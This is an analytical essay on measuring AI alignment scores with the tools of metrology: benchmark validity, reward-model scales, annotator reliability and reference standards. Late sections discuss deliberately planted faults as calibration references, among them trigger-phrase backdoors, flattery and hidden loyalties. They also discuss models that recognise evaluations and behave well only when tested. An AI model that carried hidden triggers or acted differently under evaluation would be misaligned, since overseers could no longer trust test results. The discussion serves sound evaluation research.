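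In a regression by Desai and colleagues on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the effect of concept disappeared. Part of what judge models measure therefore seems to come from the scoring method, which should concern anyone who uses them as instruments.

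One of their cases is BBQ, a bias benchmark whose name can mislead. Its accuracy score is often the only bias result in commercial model releases. In a typical item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and model rankings on BBQ accuracy tracked rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks.

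A concept like bias may have several parts that need not vary together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Their result supports the second premise whether the benchmarks are flawed or the concept has several parts, because in both cases a single number for "safety" or "alignment" has no settled meaning.

Repeating a measurement cannot establish what an alignment score means. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence that would support a score's meaning: the test covers the whole construct and not just the easy parts, the score correlates with some outside criterion, and it correlates with related measures but not with unrelated ones. A chain of calibrations provides none of this evidence.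 Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, and a calibration certificate would probably make that worse.

One option is to measure something narrower than alignment and define it by the procedure used to measure it. Engineers did this with hardness. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, raises the force to a fixed higher value, lowers it again and records how much deeper the cone sits than it did under the first small force. The score is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 mm, so a cone that ends up 0.08 mm deeper gives a hardness of 60. Rockwell hardness is defined as whatever this test measures, so engineers didn't have to settle what hardness really is. They found out separately what the score is useful for predicting.

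An alignment score could be defined by the procedure that produces it. The developer would publish the prompts, the sampling settings, the raters' instructions and the counting rule, and name the result after the procedure, such as "harm rate under protocol H-1". The score's validity for a given use would then depend on whether it predicts outcomes such as complaints or injuries in deployment, which researchers can study while others work on calibration. Under this definition, the developer could no longer justifiably call the result "harmlessness", though press offices may still do so.

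Another reply is to borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits with tests, which has dealt with contested constructs for about a century. *Towards an alignment of engineering and psychometric approaches to uncertainty in measurement* (2017) argues that metrology and psychometrics have been converging. Metrologists moved from talking about errors to modelling uncertainty, and psychometricians from "true scores" to probabilistic models of a single trait.

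Desai and colleagues used one of these models, item response theory, which estimates an AI model's hidden trait from its right and wrong answers. They predicted held-out answers on pairs of benchmarks, once with a shared trait and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate traits improved the predictions by 0.012 for capability benchmarks on the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but a developer could use such a test to check whether two "harmlessness" scores measure the same trait before linking them to one reference.

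Disagreements during measurement can also improve the definition. *The Measurement Revolution?* treats a mismatch between human and AI labels as a possible sign that the definition is ambiguous, without assuming that the humans are right. On that view, definition and measurement proceed together, and requiring validity to be established first is too strict. These replies do not remove the worry about false assurance, which applies to any traceable score that a developer publishes under a broader name than its procedure justifies.

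### Calls for a metrology of AI

Several groups have called for a metrology of AI, but they mean different things by it. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed a profession of "model metrologists" who would specialise in evaluating language models, much as specialists took over instrument making after Galileo, who had built his own telescopes. These metrologists would test models for particular uses rather than general abilities, with fresh examples each time. The paper's example is Air Canada, which a court ordered to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. An airline could write down its policies, have another model play difficult customers and check the chatbot's answers against the rules. This is close to defining a quantity by the procedure used to measure it, but the main aim was to build tests that predict performance in use.

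*The Singapore Consensus* uses "metrology" to mean precise and repeatable risk measurement. It describes current methods as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, and as having weak construct validity for concepts such as deception and power-seeking. According to the paper, better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins and make AI systems easier to compare.

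Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a formal theory that would require anyone making a measurement claim to declare, among other things, the objects measured, the number system used and the mapping from objects to numbers. Perrier is the most explicit about traceability, but applies it mainly to hardware, where quantities such as power already have SI units. For alignment with human values, Perrier turns to psychometrics. The proposal is an outline and contains no measurements.

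NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) starts from the missing measurand. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on its blog, write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurements are valid. They list open questions in three groups:

- **Validity:** how to establish construct validity, how far results generalise beyond the test, how to design and assess benchmarks (including their sensitivity to prompts and their overlap with training data), and when to rely on newer instruments such as judge models and models' internal activations.
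- **Interpretation:** how to quantify and communicate uncertainty, which human or other non-AI baselines to use, how to compare models or combine evaluations, and what a report should contain.
- **Measurement in the field:** how to measure the effects of AI systems and safeguards after deployment, and how to involve users, experts and the public.

The list omits reference standards and chains of calibration, though it is explicitly incomplete. Both are also uncommon in practice. Yu and colleagues found that few safety benchmarks attempt traceable calibration. The exception they name is MEDFAIR, a fairness benchmark for medical imaging that links its metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

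## The zero point and unit of a reward score

Once developers have defined a quantity, they need a scale, which determines what arithmetic makes sense. An ordinal scale, like Mohs hardness, only ranks things. Celsius is an interval scale. Its degrees are all the same size, so differences are meaningful, but its zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Mass has a ratio scale, with equal steps and a true zero, so 20 kg is twice 10 kg. Developers routinely average and subtract reward scores, which requires at least an interval scale, but preference data provide one only in part.

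### A separate zero for every prompt

Let r(x, y) be a reward model's score for response y to prompt x. Now add a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the added number cancels:

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding c(x) to both scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the training loss and benchmark accuracy also stay the same. The number c(x) could be +50 for poems and −3 for tax questions, and no comparison between two answers to the same prompt would reveal it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute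 measurement device".

RLHF does not fix the zero point either. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, note that a policy's probabilities for all responses to a prompt must add up to 1. Training can therefore only shift probability from one response to another, and adding the same bonus to every response's reward does not favor any such shift.

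The missing zero doesn't affect a comparison between two policies that answer the same prompts. Suppose the old policy scores 2 and 5 on two prompts and the new one scores 3 and 6, a mean gain of 1. Adding 10 to every score on the first prompt raises both means by 5, so the gain is still 1. But if the developer had tested the old policy only on the first prompt and the new one only on the second, the new policy would have been ahead by 4 before the change (6 against 2) and behind by 6 after it (6 against 12). A single policy's mean score, such as 1.8, is also arbitrary, since another equally accurate reward model could give it any other value.

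Real reward models' scores depend more on the prompt than people's ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to one prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness, the share was 34% to 64% for six open reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 46% and 50%, so a judge's grades also depend on the prompt. They also ranked five policies by mean reward after assigning them different mixes of prompts. In 20 such assignments, the ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts 0 to 12 times, depending on the reward model.

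Subtracting each prompt's average score, an obvious fix, can make comparisons across prompts worse. Using an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated reference responses to each prompt and subtracted their mean score from the scores of the responses being tested. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, as a developer might when selecting training data. For all six reward models the selection got worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in HelpSteer have better responses than others, and the raw scores reflected part of that difference. Training on preference data allows a reward model to learn this difference but doesn't require it.

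Ratings can supply each prompt's average score, which comparisons leave out, because a model trained on ratings has to match that average as well as the differences between responses. In the same work, models trained on ratings selected more helpful responses than models trained only on the differences, by 0.12 points at the larger of two model sizes. Their accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%), so an accuracy benchmark would have favoured the models that selected less helpful responses.

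Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend as a way to train better reward models. Enough of these comparisons would connect the prompts, leaving a single arbitrary constant for the whole model. However, annotators would have to make judgments such as whether a good limerick is better than a correct tax calculation.

### What one unit means

The unit of a Bradley-Terry reward is the logit, one step in the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1 between two responses' rewards corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to odds of about 7.4 to 1. Chess's Elo ratings also measure log-odds, but in smaller units. 400 Elo points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so one logit is about 174 points.

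Rescaling the scores changes the predicted preferences, so the unit isn't arbitrary as the zero is. But the unit depends on assuming that annotators' judgements vary logistically. If they follow a standard normal distribution instead, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response an 84% chance of being preferred, rather than 73%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that also learn how widely opinions of each response vary. The predicted preference then depends on the gap divided by the combined spread. Multiplying all scores and spreads by ten leaves this preference unchanged, so the unit becomes arbitrary too.

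The unit also depends on how carefully annotators read. In Xing's *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log odds of a choice equal the real difference in value times a multiplier for attention, plus any default tendency. If attention is equal across comparisons, halving it, perhaps by paying annotators per item, also halves every gap in the reward model. If attention varies, a gap near zero can mean that two responses are about equally good or that one contains a serious error few annotators noticed, and collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which is true.

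Whether a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% for a given reward model depends on the model's probability calibration. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested calibration on RewardBench 2 by converting each model's scores for four responses into probabilities that each response is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

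Accuracy can't replace this test because it depends only on the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer needs only this order to pick the best of several responses. That seems right, but averaging scores requires more than their order.

Later processing can destroy a sound unit. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. One unit then equals one standard deviation of that group's rewards, which differs from prompt to prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave judges a bonus for verdicts that stayed correct when the two responses swapped places. Within a group, the bonus doubled every correct verdict's reward, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled it, leaving practically no effect on training.

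A Bradley-Terry reward with good probability calibration has an interval scale within each prompt. The difference between two responses' scores has a true zero, where people prefer each response equally often. If nobody has checked the probability calibration, it is safe to assume only an ordinal scale within each prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't establish even an order for responses to different prompts.

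### A higher mean with a lower win rate

Suppose the unit is constant and a developer compares a new policy with an old one on the same four prompts. This avoids both problems discussed so far, but the mean reward can still be misleading.

| Prompt | Gain in reward | Predicted chance that people prefer the new response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | 99.9% |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% |
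| Average | +1 | 45.1% |

The mean reward rises by 1, but the expected win rate is about 45%, so people would prefer the old policy more often than not. This is lower than the 73% a reader might infer from the mean gain, because the sigmoid function σ flattens out at large gaps. If the gain on the first prompt were 3 instead of 7, the mean gain would fall from 1 to 0, but the expected win rate would fall only to 44%.

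Mean reward and win rate are different measurands, and neither is wrong. A logit measures how reliably people choose one response over another, so mean reward does not measure how much better a response is. For example, correcting the only spelling mistake in a letter is a small improvement, but it could raise the reward by 7 because nearly everyone might prefer the corrected letter.

Large gains are also hard to check. A gap of 7 implies that the better response loses about once in 1,100 comparisons, so confirming it would take thousands of votes on a single pair. In practice, the reward model mostly extrapolates such numbers. A second reward model with gains of +2, −1, −1 and −1 would rank the responses in the same order as the first on every prompt and have the same accuracy. But its mean gain would be −0.25, so the developer would keep the old policy.

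### Preferences that no score can fit

So far the argument has assumed that some set of scores reproduces people's choices. Xing gives an exact test for this. Take the log odds of each preference and add them up around a loop, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. If scores exist, the sum is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Xing also proves the converse. If the sum is zero around every loop and the comparisons connect all the responses, a set of scores fits exactly and is unique up to an added constant.

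Scores fail most plainly when preferences form a cycle, for example when 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Each preference has log odds of 0.41, so the sum around the cycle is 1.22. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair. No error message shows that the preferences have been lost.

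Preferences can fail the test without being cyclic. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C (Xing's example, with percentages added). A is the favourite, since it wins both its comparisons. Yet with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by a wide margin. Xing shows that when preferences are close to even, the fit amounts to a weighted least-squares compromise between the observed log odds, with weights that depend on how often annotators saw each pair. If they saw A against B three times as often as the other pairs, and their preferences stayed the same, the scores would be about 1.14 for A and 0.95 for B, which puts A first.

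Xing looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their sum of squares. This share averaged 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was exactly true, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The effect is probably real, but it is small for ranking whole chatbots. It may not come from limited attention, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce loops.

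Reward models get much less scrutiny from this test because each response in typical training data appears in only one comparison. That leaves no loops to add up, so the test can't detect a problem.

### Linking scales with anchor responses

Each Bradley-Terry fit sets its own zero, so ratings from separate fits are like heights measured from the floors of different buildings. Raychev and colleagues trained small policies to write stories and had one fixed judge compare them. They fitted Elo ratings separately for several groups of contestants, setting one contestant's rating to zero in each group. One training setup peaked at 961 in a small group and at 1,488 in the group that contained every setup. Subtracting these ratings would suggest that the setup beats itself 95% of the time. Its lead over one rival was similar in both groups, at 158 points and about 135. Raychev and colleagues therefore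 warn against subtracting ratings across groups.

If two groups share a contestant, the difference between its two ratings gives an estimate of the offset. The same idea works for reward models. A developer could keep two fixed responses to every prompt, a poor one (L) and a good one (H), have every reward model score them, and report

anchored score = (r(y) − r(L)) / (r(H) − r(L))

If a reward model scores the two anchors at 1.2 and 5.2 and a new response at 3.2, the anchored score is (3.2 − 1.2)/(5.2 − 1.2) = 0.5. A model that doubled these scores and added 10 would give 12.4, 20.4 and 16.4, and the anchored score would still be 0.5. The arbitrary zero and unit cancel because the anchors fix the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale.

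Researchers already use versions of this in training. *RRC* (2026) has a judge compare each new response with a small set of anchor responses and rewards it according to how many it beats. The anchors don't come from the policy in training, so the standard of comparison stays fixed while the policy changes. But because the reward is a count, a policy that beats every anchor can't score any higher.

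Fang and colleagues use two quality thresholds in place of anchor responses. If opinions of a response have mean r and spread s, the probability that it clears a threshold t is Φ((r − t)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for r and s. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time must have r = 1 and s = 1. In their experiments on real data, though, other reward models or judges labelled whether a response cleared a threshold, so the fixed points depended on instruments that also needed calibration.

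Two anchors fix only two points on a scale. A mercury and an alcohol thermometer can agree at 0 °C and 100 °C and still differ at 50 °C, and two reward models can likewise agree on both anchors and differ everywhere in between. Anchors also cannot repair preferences that fail the loop test, because a response's standing would then depend on which anchors it is compared with. The choice of anchors affects the result too. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the mean scores of reference responses, how much this worsened their selections depended on which language model had written the references.

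Somebody also has to establish how good each anchor is, by a method that doesn't rely on the reward models the anchors are meant to align. If the good anchor is a mediocre poem for one prompt and a flawless proof for another, a score of 0.5 represents a different level of quality on each, and averaging the two scores brings back the problem of a separate zero for every prompt.

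## What could serve as a reference for alignment scores

Chemists can buy certified reference materials with known values, such as NIST's tin solution. Nobody appears to offer an equivalent for alignment scores. Possible references include people's preference labels, expert panels, large reward models, test items with known answers, and models with deliberately introduced faults.

### What a certificate promises

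Possolo and colleagues list the qualities that NIST expects of every value it certifies. The value must describe the stated property, be free of bias within the stated uncertainty and be traceable to a higher reference. It must hold for any portion of the material above a minimum size, which chemists call homogeneity, and stay stable for a stated period if the user stores and handles the material properly. The certificate gives the material's intended use and expiry date. NIST sometimes revises certificates, as in 2019, when it reissued its 1999 certificate for a type of cast iron after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

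For alignment, the reference material might be 1,000 pairs of responses, and the certified value might be the average share of adult English speakers in Kenya who prefer the first response in a pair. The set would be homogeneous if a random draw of 200 pairs gave the same average, within a stated margin. It would be stable if the same population gave similar answers next year. The certificate might restrict the set to calibrating judges of helpfulness, because the same pairs could be useless for judging harm.

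A material can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. NIST also supplies reference materials with non-certified values, which laboratories use to make results from different methods comparable or to check that a process is stable. Early references for alignment scores would probably belong in this lower grade.

### A word list treated as an instrument

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) examines a set of human labels, WS353, as a metrologist would examine a measuring instrument. WS353 is a list of 353 word pairs, and 13 to 16 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. Researchers used the average ratings as a standard for programs that predict similarity, scoring each program by how closely its ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking. The list had more than 1,500 citations by the time of the paper.

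The raters did not agree especially well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59, just below the minimum of 0.6 that linguists usually want before they publish. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Ratings of the same pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points, and those for "precedent" and "antecedent" ranged from 0 to 9.5.

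Welty and colleagues then measured the list's resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. They showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. Thirteen raters judged each of 200 such comparisons. When the original averages were at least 1.8 points apart, the new answers matched them 95% of the time. Smaller gaps were less reliable, and 46% of the gaps between word pairs on the list are smaller than 1.8. Much of the ranking that programs had to match was therefore close to arbitrary.

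They also collected the ratings again from 50 new raters, using the original instructions. The new averages correlated well with the old ones (0.87), but a few had changed a lot. The similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, presumably because people had forgotten Yasser Arafat's part in peace talks. A certified reference value for that pair would therefore have needed an expiry date.

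Welty and colleagues re-examined four published programs and concluded that the list was not precise enough to tell them apart. The programs' scores on the list, which were correlations with the average ratings, ranged from 0.739 to 0.841 and had looked like steady progress. When the researchers correlated the programs with one rater at a time, the mean correlations were only 0.50 to 0.56, with standard deviations above 0.1. No two programs differed significantly (p-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.72).

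This conclusion may be too strong. All four programs were compared with the same raters, but the test appears to have treated each program's correlations as a separate sample. Comparing the programs rater by rater would remove much of the variation between raters and might have revealed a difference. Welty and colleagues also found the same ranking when they scored the programs against two new sets of ratings.

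The scores themselves were less stable. The best program's score fell from 0.841 to 0.748 on one new collection and to 0.670 on the other, below the worst program's original score of 0.739. A score therefore means little unless the developer says which version of the reference they used.

### How well annotators agree on preferences

Every item in WS353 had at least 13 ratings, whereas a pair in a preference dataset often has only one label, which is weak evidence of what people prefer. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options for each item. All three agreed on 39% of the items, compared with the 6% expected from guessing, but they gave three different answers on 8%.

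Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, and with so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points.

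Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that people with no opinion about something will still give a number if asked. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found that when one annotator rated two similar prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should change the rating. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

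Averaging may not remove these inconsistencies. The more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who gives almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. A reference value for harm would still depend on which annotators the certifier excluded, so the certificate would have to state the exclusion rule.

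Some labels are mistakes. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) checked HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, by having GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair four times. GPT-4 reversed the human label on 1,376 of the 5,103 pairs in a mixed test set (27%) and on 42% of another test set. The mixed set also had 38 pairs with an empty response or two identical ones, and 175 on which GPT-4's votes split evenly.

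The empty and duplicate pairs are clear errors, but the 1,376 reversals show only that GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed. Liu and colleagues call their corrected version clean, but its labels come from GPT-4, so they have replaced one measuring instrument, the annotators, with another.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, both labelled by humans, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model. However, it flagged under 4% of HelpSteer, which humans also labelled. A low figure doesn't prove the labels are good, because a labeller that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent to Cleanlab.

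A certifier should correct errors but record disagreement, a distinction that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also draws. To record disagreement properly, the certifier has to let annotators declare a tie. Suppose 100 annotators who must pick a side split 60 to 40. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a split is compatible with any share of hidden ties below 100%. All 100 may have a preference, or 50 may see no difference while the other 50 split 30 to 20.

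Averages over many people are much steadier than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how chatbots place advertisements, repeatedly split the data into random halves and found that the halves agreed almost perfectly (reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975). Both halves came from the same collection, so the result does not show that another population, or the same one a year later, would agree.

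A reference set built on such averages is affordable. If 64% of 400 people prefer one response, the standard uncertainty from sampling people is 2.4 percentage points. Collecting 400 votes on each of 1,000 pairs takes 400,000 judgements, which would cost $20,000 at the 5 cents each that Liu and colleagues paid. However, they expected each judgement to take 20 seconds, and judging long or technical responses would take much longer.

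### Experts and consensus values

If ordinary annotators are unreliable, a certifier could use experts' labels as the reference. For hate speech in German, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that an expert agreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 88% of items, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. On clear cases, a crowd is nearly as good as an expert and probably cheaper. An expert is most useful on items where the crowd disagrees, but other experts may disagree on those items too.

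*What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured how closely two experts agreed when rating emotional support from chatbots, again on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, and only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Unfortunately, endorsement is the closest of the three to flattery, a failure that developers particularly want to measure.

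Two judge models agreed with the average of the experts' endorsement ratings at 0.63 and 0.65, which is higher than the experts' agreement with each other. *What Users Cannot See* cautions that this does not show the judges are better than the experts. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so a judge that is no better than the experts can still agree with their average more closely than they agree with each other.

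Agreement among experts can show where their judgments are usable as a reference. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports median agreement of 0.58 among experts on aspects of empathic writing. Language models tended to agree with the experts on the aspects where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67), but crowd workers showed this pattern only weakly (0.17). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models came closer than crowd workers to human coders in 11 of 14 papers. But the average alphas were low (0.33 for language models and 0.20 for crowd workers), so neither group could replace the coders as a reference.

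In metrology, a consensus value combines results from several laboratories. According to Possolo and colleagues, it is traceable if those results are. An average of expert ratings does not meet this condition, because nobody has calibrated the experts. It could still be the starting point of a traceability chain if its users accept the panel and its instructions as the definition of the quantity. That quantity would differ from a preference share. For example, therapists' ratings are a poor reference for how many users like a reply, but a better one for whether it follows a clinical guideline.

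### A larger reward model

Researchers sometimes treat a large, accurate reward model as the "gold" standard for smaller ones, for example in experiments on over-optimisation. Such a model easily meets some of the conditions for a certificate, because its weights don't change, it gives the same response practically the same score every time, and scoring responses doesn't use it up.

The difficulty is with its assigned values. Liu and colleagues used Starling-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, to grade four policies after finding that its scores tracked human scores reasonably well. People preferred the policies' responses to the dataset's own in 51%, 58%, 80% and 80% of comparisons, and Starling-34B's mean rewards rose in the same order, from −8.5 to −7.5. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only four policies. The plot comparing Starling-34B's scores with human scores also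 used batch averages, in which errors on single responses can cancel out.

Starling-34B, the gold model, agreed with the cleaned labels of the mixed test set on only 80% of individual pairs. GPT-4 produced both those labels and the preferences used to train Starling-34B. If GPT-4 favoured long answers, for example, the model and the labels could share that bias, and comparing them would not reveal it. Shared errors may also help explain why, in *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of preference pairs, while human annotators agreed with one another on just under 80%.

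Developers could declare that one frozen model defines the scale, as a metal prototype once defined the kilogram. Scores could then be traceable to that model, but they would not measure what people prefer.

### Items with a known answer

A certifier can construct items whose correct answer is certain without asking human raters. The word-similarity dataset WS353 included one, the pair "tiger" and "tiger". For a reward model, a developer could take a correct solution to an equation and introduce an error by changing one digit, so that the original must be the better response.

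Simulations give even more control. *ABC-Align* (2026) defines a true reward as a weighted sum of 20 numbers and creates a labeller whose weights are off by a chosen amount. Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons by two human raters and two judge models with preset errors and biases, to see whether their method could recover them. Such data can show that a statistical method works, but they don't test how a real judge reads text.

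Doctored text can test a real judge, and its assigned value has almost no uncertainty, but it may not resemble what the judge will grade in use. A judge that spots every changed digit may still be poor at choosing between two tactful answers to a question about grief. Clinical chemists have the same problem with artificial blood samples, which some instruments measure differently from real blood. They call a reference material commutable if instruments measure it the same way as real samples.

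Items whose answers are certain also sit at one end of the scale, where everyone should prefer the same response. They can't be used to check a judge's verdicts on pairs that divide people 60 to 40, just as a correct zero reading on an empty kitchen scale doesn't show that the scale is accurate at 500 g.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers need a policy whose behaviour they already know to calibrate a whole evaluation, including its prompts. They could fine-tune a model to flatter users, or to misbehave after a trigger phrase, and check whether the evaluation flags it. This is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers insert bugs into a program and count how many their tests catch.

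The share of planted faults that an evaluation catches is its sensitivity. By planting the same fault at several strengths, researchers could also find the detection threshold, the weakest fault that the evaluation reliably catches. Suppose a policy misbehaves in a share f of conversations, and a judge recognises a share s of those cases and never raises a false alarm. A test of n independent conversations then flags at least one case with probability

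1 − (1 − f × s)^n

With 200 conversations and a judge that recognises 80% of misbehaviour cases, a test has a 95% chance of detecting at least one case when the policy misbehaves in 1.9% of conversations. If the judge recognises only 40%, the misbehaviour rate needed for the same chance of detection rises to 3.7%. A developer whose test finds nothing could therefore report how often the policy might still misbehave, but only if someone has measured s, the share of cases the judge recognises. Planting faults is one way to measure it.

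*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. Success at uncovering the behaviour varied greatly with the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. If one of these models served as a reference, its certificate would therefore have to specify the training method as well as the hidden behaviour.

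*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a published faulty model and the unmodified model as references. Before the main experiments, the researchers checked that their judge gave a low alignment score to a known bad example and a high one to a known good example (the scores were 0 and 95 out of 100). They required the faulty model to show misalignment in at least 15% of its responses, and it did so in 24%. To check the zero point, they scored 400 responses from the unmodified model, and the judge rated none as misaligned. When they re-scored the faulty model at the end, the rate was 28%, so this reference also needs a stated uncertainty.

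The strength of a planted fault is itself a measurement. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that misalignment rates changed with the cut-off for calling a response misaligned, although the trends from before to after fine-tuning stayed the same. The misalignment rate may also be above zero before a fault is planted. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Gemma-4-31B started with a 70% misalignment rate for deception. The benchmark therefore adjusts for the room left above the starting rate, so that a rise from 70% to 85% counts the same as one from 0% to 50%.

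Researchers could control the relative strength of the fault by diluting it, as chemists dilute a tin solution. If they send one conversation in twenty to the faulty model and the rest to the original, the mixture has on average a twentieth of the added misbehaviour. They would still have to measure the undiluted fault. The mixture might also be easier or harder to detect than a model that misbehaves slightly in every conversation.

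Mutation testing works because a program can't detect that it is being tested, but a capable language model may be able to. According to *Stated Values, Revealed Habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute report that models recognise evaluations more often as they become more capable. If the planted-fault model misbehaves whether or not it is being tested, but a naturally misaligned model behaves well in tests, the sensitivity measured on the first would be far too high for the second. Researchers could also plant test recognition, as Santos-Grueiro did in a small model, but they would have to guess how a naturally misaligned model would recognise tests.

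### What validates the reference?

Each of these candidates raises the question of what validates it, and if every reference must be checked against a better one, the chain never ends. For example, a developer might check a judge against human labels and the labels against an expert's opinion, which another expert could dispute.

Metrologists end the chain of calibrations with a convention, such as the old prototype kilogram. Welty and colleagues point out that metrology treats true values as unknowable, and that scientists without them often calibrate different instruments against one another. According to Possolo and colleagues, the national standard for some quantities may be only a written conventional method.

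A convention alone could be arbitrary, so metrologists also compare independent methods, as NIST did when it checked its weighed tin solution with a spectrometer. For alignment, three survey firms could each recruit a sample of the same population and show them the same pairs. Suppose 64%, 66% and 59% of the samples prefer the new policy, each figure with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. If those uncertainties were complete, the average of 63% would have an uncertainty of 0.9 points. But the results are further apart than those uncertainties would explain, and their spread gives the average an uncertainty of 2.1 points. There is therefore an error that none of the firms had allowed for, perhaps in how they recruited people.

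If the firms agreed, they would have established a fact about a population's choices. That is enough for a reference, even if people sometimes prefer the wrong things and even if, as a sceptic could object, alignment has no definite value independent of what anyone believes, unlike the amount of tin in a bottle.

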